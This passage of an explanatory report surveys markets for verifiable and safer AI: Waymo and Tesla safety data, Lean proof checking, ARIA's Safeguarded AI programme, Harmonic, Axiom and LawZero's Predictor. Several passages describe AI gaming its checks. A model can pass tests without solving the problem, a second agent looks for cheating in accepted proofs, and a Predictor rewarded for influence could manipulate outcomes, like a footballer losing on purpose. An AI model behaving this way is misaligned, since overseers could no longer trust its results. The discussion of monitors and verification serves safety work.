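Akur8, a French company, sells software that uses machine learning to build models of this kind. In 2024 it raised $120 million and had more than 200 insurers as customers. The software saves actuaries months of work and gives them tables they can still adjust and defend. Readable models are immediately useful to these insurers because a regulator may ask about any number in a filing.

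Akur8 is probably the closest thing to a commercial success for Rudin's approach, but it improved a method that actuaries already used, so it did not have to persuade them to give up a better opaque system. Its success also gives OpenAI and Anthropic little reason to change their general models, which are used for different work.

### Medical regulators mostly ask for results

The US Food and Drug Administration does not require AI medical devices to use readable models in order to be sold, although the stakes in medicine are higher than in most lending. By 2025 it had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Most of them analyse medical images, and many rely on neural networks. Their makers generally have to show how well the device performs and how closely it resembles one already on sale.

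IDx-DR, a system that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, was among the first to give a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. Before its authorisation in 2018, the developers tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics. The system identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of those without it. A doctor can compare these figures with human performance without understanding how the network works.

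Hospitals will pay a lot for a system with an explicit model if the results are useful enough. HeartFlow uses neural networks to outline the arteries in a heart scan, then solves the equations of fluid flow to estimate how much each narrowing restricts the blood. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays about $1,000 for the analysis. The company had revenue of $126 million in 2024 and lost $96 million. HeartFlow's system resembles the hybrids that some safety researchers favour, but it won coverage through clinical studies showing that it could spare patients an invasive test. Doctors would probably buy a cheaper opaque system that did this equally well.

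### Europe delays the demand

The European Union's AI Act could make systems that can be inspected more valuable. Its rules for high-risk systems cover credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and AI in many medical devices. Suppliers will have to document how a system works, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it clear enough that the businesses using it can interpret its results.

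These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The delay is a serious setback for a start-up that planned to sell compliance, while a large supplier can afford to wait. If the start-up spends $500,000 a month, an extra 16 months without that demand costs it $8 million, nearly as much as Guide Labs' initial funding.

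In the meantime, some demand for systems that can be inspected still comes from existing privacy law, which does not depend on the AI Act's new dates. An Austrian woman was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in her case that a person in that position can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. But neither privacy law nor the AI Act requires a model that is interpretable by design, and a lender can still try to comply by adding explanations later.

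### Waymo sells a tested system

Driverless cars are the strongest market case for a design that gives up some generality for safety. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, maps each new area in detail and tests its cars there before opening the service to the public. The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Their software represents other vehicles, people and lanes explicitly, so engineers can check separately whether it detected a cyclist and whether it planned a safe path around the cyclist.

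Waymo also uses large neural networks throughout this system, including for planning, and uses a Google model to generate realistic scenes for simulated driving. The company says a separate layer checks the paths its main model proposes. This is the same general idea as the verifier on the toy battery, but there is no mathematical proof that the car will drive safely. Waymo is therefore an example of constrained and carefully tested AI rather than an alternative to neural networks.

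Passengers have shown that they will pay for such a system. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In late 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in the San Francisco area cost $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. Some of those passengers were presumably paying for privacy, a smooth ride or the novelty of a driverless car, so the price difference doesn't reflect only the value they place on safety.

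Fortune reports Waymo's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo counts every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault, and divides the total by the miles driven. It estimates the human rate from police records in the same cities, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and raises that rate to account for unreported crashes.

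The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for only part of the difference. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, correcting for them raises the human rate by half. Without the correction, Waymo would still have about 73% fewer injury crashes. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25 million miles, it found two injury claims against Waymo, while human drivers would have had about 26.

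The figures are less informative about deaths. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than human drivers'. Waymo has driven about that far, but not without a fatal crash, so it needs many more miles to settle the question.

### Tesla's cheaper and more general approach

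Tesla is trying to make one learned system drive almost anywhere. Its cars rely on cameras, and a neural network trained on enormous amounts of driving data uses the video to control steering and speed. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in every car.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras |
| Expansion | One mapped and tested area at a time | One system meant for almost any road |
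| Cost of a car | Well over $100,000 for its older Jaguars, by outside estimates | About $40,000 for a Model Y |
| Average fare in Obi's study | $19.69 | $8.17, with a human driver on board |
| Main source of money | Alphabet and outside investors | Sales of cars and driving software |

Tesla's safety figures are not fairly comparable with Waymo's. In late 2025 Tesla reported one major collision for every 5.1 million miles that customers drove with its "Full Self-Driving" software, compared with one for every 0.7 million miles by the average American driver. That collision rate is 86% lower, but it measures a person and a computer together, because those customers had to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla also counted a different set of crashes, on a different mix of roads.

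Its robotaxis had driven too few miles in their first months to give a reliable injury rate. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, which is close to the rate in Waymo's earlier studies, and a car as safe as Waymo's has 0.7. Two injury crashes in a new service's first million miles would be about equally likely at either rate.

Many customers did not wait for better evidence. Tesla's driving software had about 1.1 million paying users at the end of 2025. They accepted having to supervise it because it worked on most roads and came in a car they already wanted. If Tesla's robotaxis come close to Waymo's safety record, Tesla's cheaper cars will put great pressure on Waymo's prices. Waymo's costs may fall by then, since its newer vehicles need fewer sensors.

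### The cost of proving safety on the road

Waymo could not have reached this point on an ordinary start-up's budget. Half a million rides a week at $20 each would bring in about $520 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $7.5 billion in 2025 on the business group that includes Waymo, although more than $2 billion of that was a one-off charge for Waymo employees' pay. In February 2026 Waymo raised another $16 billion, over fifteen times what AMI raised. The number of rides shows strong demand, but Waymo has not yet met the test of being profitable in its niche.

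Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, used detailed maps, lidar and separate stages of software, as Waymo does, but it still failed. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year, after spending more than $10 billion. Design alone therefore cannot explain Waymo's success. Patience, honest reporting and better engineering probably all mattered.

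Regulators can also withdraw permission from Waymo. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, Fortune reports. The company paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year but continued on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

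The ban shows that a self-driving car can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do and still behave badly in a rare situation that a person would understand at once. But expanding in stages limited the damage to the business, because California could close the freeways to Waymo's cars without ending the company's city service.

The passengers and the regulator could judge the cars by how they drove, without reading the neural networks. This weakens the case for a company whose main selling point is an explanation, at least where mistakes are frequent enough to count. Waymo could collect 270 million miles of evidence because a city can tolerate some minor crashes while a service improves. An electricity company cannot let a new controller cause a series of blackouts to find out how often it fails, so it has much more reason to pay for a model that its engineers can check in advance.

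## Can verified AI hold a market of its own, or do the large developers absorb it?

A formal proof is the most thorough check an engineer can make in advance, but few buyers could afford one in the past. Proving the seL4 kernel correct took about nine times as long as designing and writing it. Language models now write proofs millions of lines long, which makes verification far cheaper but also brings OpenAI and Anthropic into a business that a few specialised companies had hoped to lead.

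### How an untrusted model can give a trusted result

An answer can be hard to find and easy to check. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 is right, even if it was a lucky guess. AI companies rely on this difference when they use formal proofs. A language model that sometimes makes mistakes writes the proof, and a small conventional program accepts or rejects it.

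Many of these companies use Lean, a free programming language in which people can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example, which looks like this with different names:

```lean
theorem swap_sides (x y : Nat) (h : x = y) : y = x := by
  exact h.symm
```

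The first line is the theorem. For any whole numbers `x` and `y`, if `h` is a proof that x = y, then y = x. The second line is the proof, which swaps the two sides of `h`. Lean expands this into a fully detailed argument, and its kernel, a small program, checks each step against fixed rules of logic.

If a language model had written `exact h` instead, Lean would have rejected it, because `h` proves x = y, not y = x. The model could then read the error message and try again, thousands of times if necessary. However many attempts it takes, the user has to trust only the kernel, not the model.

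### A correct proof of the wrong specification

The kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one the user needed. Harmonic's *Aristotle*, the product page for a verification tool, illustrates the tool's method with Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014 in software that protected much of the web. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in memory, which sometimes included passwords. Harmonic wants to prove the property "The response is never longer than the request."

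This program has that property, and Lean accepts the proof:

```lean
def reply (message : List Char) : List Char := []

theorem reply_not_longer (message : List Char) :
    (reply message).length ≤ message.length := by
  simp [reply]
```

The program sends an empty reply to every message. An empty reply is never too long, so the proof that the program meets its specification is correct, even though the program is useless. A worse program could answer a five-letter message with five letters of somebody's password and still satisfy the specification. A better specification would require the reply to be an exact copy of the message, which rules out both programs.

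A similar problem arises when AI translates an existing proof into Lean. *AIProver* (2026) uses a separate judge to check whether the translation follows the original argument without new assumptions. An extra assumption can make a proof worthless by introducing a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a system that uses a second AI agent to look for cheating after Lean has accepted a proof. This probably catches many tricks, but the second agent can also make mistakes.

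Specifications are easier to get right in mathematics than in business. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. The full specification of a bank's payment system could run to hundreds of pages, and the bank's staff might disagree about parts of it.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA backed Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be released only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) explains that advanced AI would help build a gatekeeper for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid, and that the gatekeeper would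 keep other AI agents within agreed limits.

One part of the programme developed languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another was supposed to train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and other real systems.

For the machine-learning part, Dalrymple's team invited applications in June 2025 for a single grant of £18 million. The winner had to be a British non-profit with world-class cybersecurity and find at least £3.6 million elsewhere. Companies and universities could not hold the grant themselves, but a leading AI developer could set up a separate non-profit to apply. The team imposed these conditions because it thought the technology could have global consequences if it worked. It also asked applicants to predict their progress over two years, allowing for how much AI would improve anyway.

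Applications closed on 1 October, and by the end of November ARIA had cancelled the competition without choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the grant was meant to create would probably "come online soon by default". Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

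This decision is easy to understand, because £18 million would have paid for about half a day of Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026.

ARIA then dropped its plan to build products for physical systems such as energy networks. Dalrymple's team explained on the updated programme page that AI progress had disproved one of the programme's hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. If developers had withheld such models, a power company might have been able to benefit from them only through a gatekeeper. A power company that can already use a powerful model directly has less reason to wait for one.

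Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In it, she redirects the £18 million to open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents write and check formal proofs. She also concludes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It will start with cybersecurity, partly because AI is making attacks easier. Work on energy and transport is still planned for later.

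The new tools should also handle systems that are too complex for an ordinary proof, such as a power grid run by a neural network. AI would search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. For a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, the ball's energy can serve as a certificate. If the energy always falls while the ball is moving, the ball must eventually settle. Nobody could write down the equivalent quantity for a power grid by hand, but a neural network might learn one.

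Ammann expects people to spend more of their time on specifications as AI takes over the proofs, so the toolkit should help them find hidden assumptions and overlooked cases. By December 2026 Dalrymple's former programme was taking applications from teams that would build verified security software in eight-week sprints, while a central team tried to break it. Dalrymple suggested, as a first demonstration, a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

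The cancelled grant is good evidence that the large developers will absorb verified AI, because Dalrymple had wanted a separate, safety-minded organisation to do the work and still decided that general models would make it unnecessary. But his decision was based on a forecast. Nobody trained the specialised system, so nobody knows how it would have compared with the frontier models of 2026.

ARIA will also give its tools to the companies it might have competed with. Dalrymple, quoted by ARIA, expects frontier developers to train their models on tasks such as verifying a firewall. Cheating is much harder on these tasks because a proof has to cover every case, whereas a model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem. Dalrymple calls the arrangement a win-win because better models would make the tools more useful, but it is less good for a start-up that hoped to sell similar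 tools.

### The specialists in mathematics

Harmonic and Axiom Math are the best-funded companies focused on machine-checked proof. Vlad Tenev, who runs the share-trading company Robinhood, co-founded Harmonic. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Harmonic has raised rounds of $75 million, $100 million and, most recently, $120 million. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

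Carina Hong left a doctorate at Stanford to build Axiom, which raised $64 million in October 2025 and $200 million in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). Its system, AxiomProver, got a perfect score on the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult undergraduate mathematics exam. By May 2026, five leading journals had accepted papers based on AxiomProver's proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

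| | Harmonic | Axiom Math |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $295 million | $264 million |
| Latest reported valuation | $1.45 billion | $1.6 billion |
| First market | Mathematics | Mathematics, with sales planned to hedge funds and traders |
| Market since 2026 | Software and chip design | AI-generated software |

These valuations depend far more on hope than on sales. The Information reported in 2025 that Hong had no product yet and planned to sell to hedge funds and quantitative traders. Sacra found that Axiom still had no revenue in early 2026.

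SiliconANGLE quotes two of Axiom's investors, Matt Kraning and C.C. Gong of Menlo Ventures, who argue that a language model produces plausible code but can never guarantee that the code is correct, however much the model improves. They are right about a language model on its own. But OpenAI and Anthropic can also connect their models to a proof checker such as Lean, so the investors' argument supports proof checkers more than it supports Axiom. Menlo Ventures has also invested heavily in Anthropic and could profit whichever company wins.

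The two specialists, Harmonic and Axiom, have not moved far from the dominant design either. In 2025 Harmonic described Aristotle as a search through possible Lean proofs, guided by a large transformer like those in language models. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026), writing for Axiom, mention "our in-house AI models". In-house training could still start from another company's open-weight model, as Cursor's did. Either way, both systems are trustworthy because of a free checker that neither company owns.

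### General models catch up

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The original proof was 129 pages long and relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

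Seven weeks later, Axiom reported a larger formalization, of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work required resolving 34 significant differences from the published argument. The two companies worked on different theorems, so their results cannot show whose system is better, but they show that a specialist could still do work of the highest standard in late 2026.

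General models had also begun to discover new mathematics. In May, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, told Axios that Axiom's work was "complementary, but different" because Axiom paired ordinary papers with machine-checked proofs. That difference shrank in September, when Claude, also a general model, wrote its machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

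Other researchers had already seen the specialists' lead mostly disappear. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* explains that general language models used to write Lean so badly that developers often had to train them for it, but that recent models have largely closed the gap. In its tests, stronger models gained the most from access to suitable tools. *Ax-Prover* (2025), which is unrelated to Axiom's system, points out that specialised training can make a model worse at using other tools and working with people. Lean's library of mathematics also keeps changing, so a model trained on an older version may use commands that no longer work.

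Some provers are now built on the large developers' products. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes one that runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, a general coding agent, and uses an agent based on Google's Gemini to sketch proofs in ordinary language. The prover's own contribution is the software that connects these models to Lean and searches for useful theorems.

Specialised training still has some value. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a new attempt at it, and cites Goedel-Prover-V2, which learned to repair its own proofs using Lean's error messages. A smaller model trained only for proofs might also be much cheaper to run. But Lean accepts a correct proof from any model, so customers have no reason to pay extra for one from a specialist. Once several companies can prove the same theorem, they have to compete on price and speed.

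Mathematics is a good test of an AI's ability but a poor source of income. A verified classification of finite simple groups would be a great achievement, but hardly anyone would pay for it. Harmonic and Axiom seem to have reached the same conclusion, since both now want to sell to software developers.

### From theorems to software and chips

In October 2026, Harmonic extended Aristotle to programs in C and chip designs in Verilog, a language many engineers use to describe circuits. KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that customers pay based on usage.

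A conventional program that uses no AI first translates the customer's code into Lean, so a language model cannot change the code it is supposed to check. The customer can write the property to be proved or describe it in English and have AI write the theorem. Aristotle then searches for a proof and returns a proof with a list of assumptions, a counterexample that makes the code fail, or a report that the result is inconclusive. The riskiest step is the translation from English, since it can produce a specification that the customer did not intend.

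Harmonic names two users. Tensordyne, a chip company, found bugs in its most difficult circuit that appeared only after 110,000 clock cycles, so a simulation that stopped after 50,000 would have missed them. At DIII-D, a nuclear fusion laboratory in San Diego, Aristotle rebuilt a control algorithm from one research paper and a 254-word prompt. In four hours it also verified the safety of the C code and produced an equivalent hardware design. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) traces the four-hour figure to a research abstract from General Atomics, which operates the laboratory.

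The fusion example also shows how easily a customer could misunderstand what a proof covers. For C programs, Harmonic offers to prove the absence of undefined behaviour, which includes errors such as reading past the end of a list. Such a proof is valuable for a reactor's control software, but it does not establish that the algorithm will keep the plasma stable. To prove that, somebody would have to supply a world model of the plasma and a specification of its acceptable states.

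Neither example shows how much the user paid or whether it will keep paying. VERSES had satisfied pilot customers too. But Harmonic has chosen a much better market than VERSES did, because chip designers already buy formal verification. In 1994 a flaw in the Pentium processor's division circuit cost Intel $475 million, and the industry has taken formal verification tools seriously since. Cadence, a supplier of chip-design software, bought the verification company Jasper in 2014 for about $170 million.

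A chip designer also bears most of the cost of its own mistakes. Suppose correcting a finished chip costs $20 million, and a better verifier reduces the chance of needing to do so from 10% to 5%. The verifier is then worth $1 million for each new design, so the designer has a reason to buy it even without a regulator. The benefit also appears sooner, since a counterexample that reproduces a real bug is convincing on the first day.

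Falling costs might help or hurt a company that charges for proof. Harmonic would need $145 million in annual revenue to justify its valuation at ten times revenue. Customers would have to pay for 1.1 million lines of verified code a year at $127 per line, which is what seL4's developers expected a second kernel to cost. If competition pushed the price down to $1 per line, they would have to pay for 145 million lines. AI agents now write enough code to make this possible, but only if many people who have never bought a proof decide they want one.

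Investors are still funding verified AI. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* covers a company founded in early 2026 by the Stanford computer scientist Clark Barrett and two others. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, describes a London start-up that raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes SF-Tensor, a start-up that is formalising the low-level language of Nvidia's chips to verify the programs that run on them. The number of new companies shows only that investors expect demand, and it will make competition harder for all of them.

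### Amazon's automated reasoning

Amazon has used formal methods on a much larger scale than any start-up. Barrett helped create cvc5, a free program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. Barrett reports in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that Amazon's systems now call it billions of times a day. Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses it to help analyse specifications and generate tests. Amazon has also used such programs for years to check access rules, for example whether a stranger could read a customer's stored files.

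In August 2025 Amazon released a product that applies the same idea to what chatbots tell people. A company uploads a document such as its leave policy, and AI turns the text into logical rules for the company's staff to review. Suppose the policy grants parental leave only to full-time employees with more than 12 months' service:

$$\text{eligible} \iff \text{full-time} \;\land\; \text{months} > 12$$

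A chatbot tells an employee, "You have worked here full-time for eight months, so you qualify." A language model translates this into three statements: full-time is true, months is 8 and eligible is true. The solver finds that they contradict the rule, and the company can block the answer or have the chatbot correct it.

The logic is exact, but the policy can be mistranslated into rules. If the policy was meant to include people with exactly 12 months' service and the rule leaves them out, they will be rejected every time. Harmonic can translate code with a fixed procedure because code already has a precise meaning, while Amazon has to rely on a language model to interpret the chatbot's English. Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99%. At that rate, a business with as many conversations as Airbnb's 80,000 a day could still get about 800 wrong verdicts daily. That would be a great improvement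 for a helpdesk, but it is weaker than the guarantee Lean gives for a theorem.

Billions of calls a day strongly suggest that automated reasoning is useful, but they are only weak evidence that anyone can support a business by selling it separately. Most of the calls are small checks inside Amazon's own services, and Amazon does not report separate sales for the chatbot product. Because cvc5 is free, its creators earn no licence fees from these calls. Amazon makes money by offering a more reliable cloud service, and it can include the checks at little extra cost.

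Amazon has also hired much of the expertise. Lorica (2026) notes in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that Leo de Moura, who created Lean, is now a vice-president at Amazon's cloud division. Amazon is absorbing this expertise as a cloud company, and it can attach the same checks to models from many developers. A start-up in this market therefore has to worry about Amazon as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

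### What a specialist could still own

Verification has succeeded as a method. Anthropic and Axiom have used Lean for very large proofs, and Amazon uses solvers throughout its cloud. Meanwhile, the case for a separate proof-writing AI has become much weaker. Dalrymple cancelled a project to build one before it began, and general models now do the work that Harmonic and Axiom became known for. Most provers were always similar to language models, so the large developers caught up easily.

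A company can still sell the tools and services that support a proof. Proving anything about a Verilog design first requires a precise description of how Verilog behaves and a translation of the customer's files. This work is slow and specialised, but a company can reuse it for every customer. Tensordyne's engineers also praised Aristotle for finding ambiguities in their specifications, which may be as valuable to them as the proofs. A business with these tools could use whichever language model was best or cheapest, and would benefit as frontier models improved.

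Customers' need for secrecy might also protect such a company. Harmonic lets customers run Aristotle on their own machines, which matters to a chip designer who does not want to send an unreleased design to OpenAI. But the customer could also run an open-weight model with Lean on those machines, so this advantage will last only as long as Harmonic's other tools are better.

Large developers could copy the tools. Anthropic's agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and accurately describing a programming language is a much smaller job. ARIA also intends to give its toolkit away. It would be harder for large developers to copy what a company learns from years of experience with a particular industry's failures, for example that a grid specification needs an upper limit on voltage as well as a lower one.

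Customers may also want someone independent to review the specification. If Claude writes a program, the proof and the theorem, Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but not that the theorem protects the customer. Ammann's thesis raises a related problem. A regulator who receives a proof needs a good reason to believe that it applies to the system actually in use. A trusted firm could charge for checking both, as an accountant charges for an audit. But it would need to hire more people as it grew, unless AI could do part of the review without making it less trustworthy.

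For now, chip verification looks like the best chance of a profitable niche. Customers there already have budgets, pay for their own errors and can write fairly precise specifications. General software is a larger market, but most of its buyers still accept testing. The battery company falls between the two. Its customers could lose a lot from a bad decision, and its world model is simple enough to check. It will probably get its proofs from someone else's language model and charge for knowing which limits a battery must respect. Some of that knowledge will come from its customers' own records, so the largest utilities might eventually decide they can do without the company.

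## Could success in a narrow market change what the large developers do?

The battery company may never sell anything outside the electricity industry, and Google or Amazon may copy its best ideas. The company could still change, in several ways, how the large developers build or release their own models.

### Imitation and purchase

The most direct way this could happen is for a large company to copy the safer feature. Open Whisper Systems, a small group that relied mainly on grants, developed a free method of encrypting messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. WhatsApp, which had about a billion users, finished adding it to its app in April 2016. The group's own app, Signal, had far fewer users, so the group protected many more people through WhatsApp than through Signal.

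WhatsApp kept the same product, and its users hardly noticed the change. A verifier, or a monitor for AI agents, could spread the same way, but a new kind of general model probably could not.

A large company can also buy the small one, but it then decides what happens to the safety feature, and the founders can't count on it to keep a constraint that reduces sales. When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it promised the founders an ethics board. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, which Google refused. The founders did gain influence inside Google, where one of them, Demis Hassabis, now leads the work on AI.

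### Customers, courts and insurers

Large customers can insist on a safer product. In the mid-1980s, when American carmakers offered hardly any cars with airbags, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos that had them. A public grid operator could similarly demand a certificate for every battery controller it buys, including those that run on OpenAI's models. That rule is practical only if someone sells certified controllers, as the battery company does. However, OpenAI would have to certify only the controller, so the rule would give it no reason to change ChatGPT.

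Injured people can use a small company's product as evidence in court. In many American states, someone who blames an injury on a product's design must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative. If an unverified controller caused a fire, the victim's lawyer could point to the battery company's product and its price. The controller's manufacturer could then hardly claim that verification was impossible or unaffordable. It is less clear how courts will apply this rule to AI, partly because they have not settled when software counts as a product.

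Insurers could let companies pay a regular premium instead of risking the cost of a lawsuit. Suppose a company's AI agents have a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and a monitor halves that chance. The monitor would save the insurer $100,000 a year on average, so it could charge customers who install one a lower premium. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that major insurers have balked at covering losses related to AI. A monitor with a good record might persuade them to cover these losses, but they would need data on accidents to set a price.

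Insurance does much less to prevent the disasters that worry Bengio. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer loses no more in a $10 billion disaster than in a $10 million one.

### How regulators forced cleaner cars

A small company can also show a regulator that a stricter rule is feasible. This happened in California in the 1960s, when car exhaust was causing severe smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers said they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. A 1960 state law required controls on new cars once a state board had approved two workable devices and given the industry about a year to prepare.

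In June 1964 the board approved four devices, all from outside suppliers. By August the carmakers had announced that they could meet the standard on their 1966 models after all, mostly by modifying their own engines. The suppliers had forced the industry to act but sold almost nothing. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

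Congress went much further in the Clean Air Act of 1970. It required 1975 models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 models, and set a similar target for nitrogen oxides for 1976 models. No car then on sale could do this. In late 1972 a new Honda engine met the 1975 limits in government tests. Honda then rebuilt the large engine of a Chevrolet Impala on the same principle, and that car met them too.

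American carmakers still won several delays. But the temporary limits were strict enough that most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust after it leaves the engine. The original limits took effect in 1980 for unburnt fuel, in 1981 for carbon monoxide and only in the mid-1990s for nitrogen oxides. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, new cars are now about 99% cleaner than 1970 models for common pollutants. Honda gained a reputation for good engineering, but the industry settled on the converter, which Honda later adopted too.

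Something similar could happen with battery controllers. A law could require certificates once a regulator had approved two suppliers' products, and Google could then comply by using its own verifier. The public would be safer even if the battery company closed, but its investors might not fund another company like it.

Car emissions rules worked partly because inspectors could measure the grams of pollution a car emitted per mile. A regulator could set a comparable limit for a battery's energy reserve, but no test measures how likely a frontier model is to escape human control. ARIA had hoped that working examples would persuade governments to require verified gatekeepers for powerful AI, but the new director of its programme now thinks a timely agreement is less likely.

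### How LawZero would train its Predictor

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, wants to supply a safety component that works with other companies' AI. Its planned system, Scientist AI, centres on the Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

The system sorts its training data into facts and claims, and counts only direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code as facts. It then has to explain why someone made each claim, and must always consider the possibility that they made it because it is true.

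Suppose the Predictor gives a new drug a 20% chance of working, and then the company that makes it announces that it works. If 95% of companies with a working drug would make that announcement, and 90% of companies with a useless drug would too, the probability rises only to 21%. Then an independent hospital reports a successful trial. If such a report is eight times as likely when a drug works as when it doesn't, the probability rises to 68%. A model that had only learned to imitate text might repeat the company's claim because hundreds of websites had copied it.

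For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that could explain the evidence. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages its answers over several explanations. People can read these explanations and check whether they support the answer.

The training data stay fixed, so the Predictor never learns from what people do with its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the reason with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. The player could predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly on purpose. If training rewarded the Predictor for its influence on events, it could learn to do the same.

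### Why accuracy might also bring safety

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" because a Predictor would have to make many related mistakes to cause a disaster, each of which training for accuracy discourages.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose the chatbot could seriously harm 100 users, but only by sending each of them 100 dangerous replies. The Predictor would have to wrongly pass all 10,000 replies as safe. If it had a 1% chance of making each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making them all would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

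They use this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent. It states that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Suppose an enormous, hypothetical collection of untrained Predictors is grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

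The inequality is easy to prove, but whether it is reassuring depends on the values of $C$ and $R$, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a Predictor must make a very specific pattern of mistakes to be dangerous. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, and so should not favour the dangerous ones.

The weak point is that a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that failed to recognise one subtle kind of manipulation might therefore pass all 10,000 replies. If poor data caused the failure, the theorem does not cover it. If the network learned badly, $R$ could be far larger than in the chatbot example. Bengio and colleagues propose looking for dangerous Predictors among many that are about equally accurate. This search could disprove the claim that $R$ is small by finding many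 dangerous Predictors, but it could not prove the claim.

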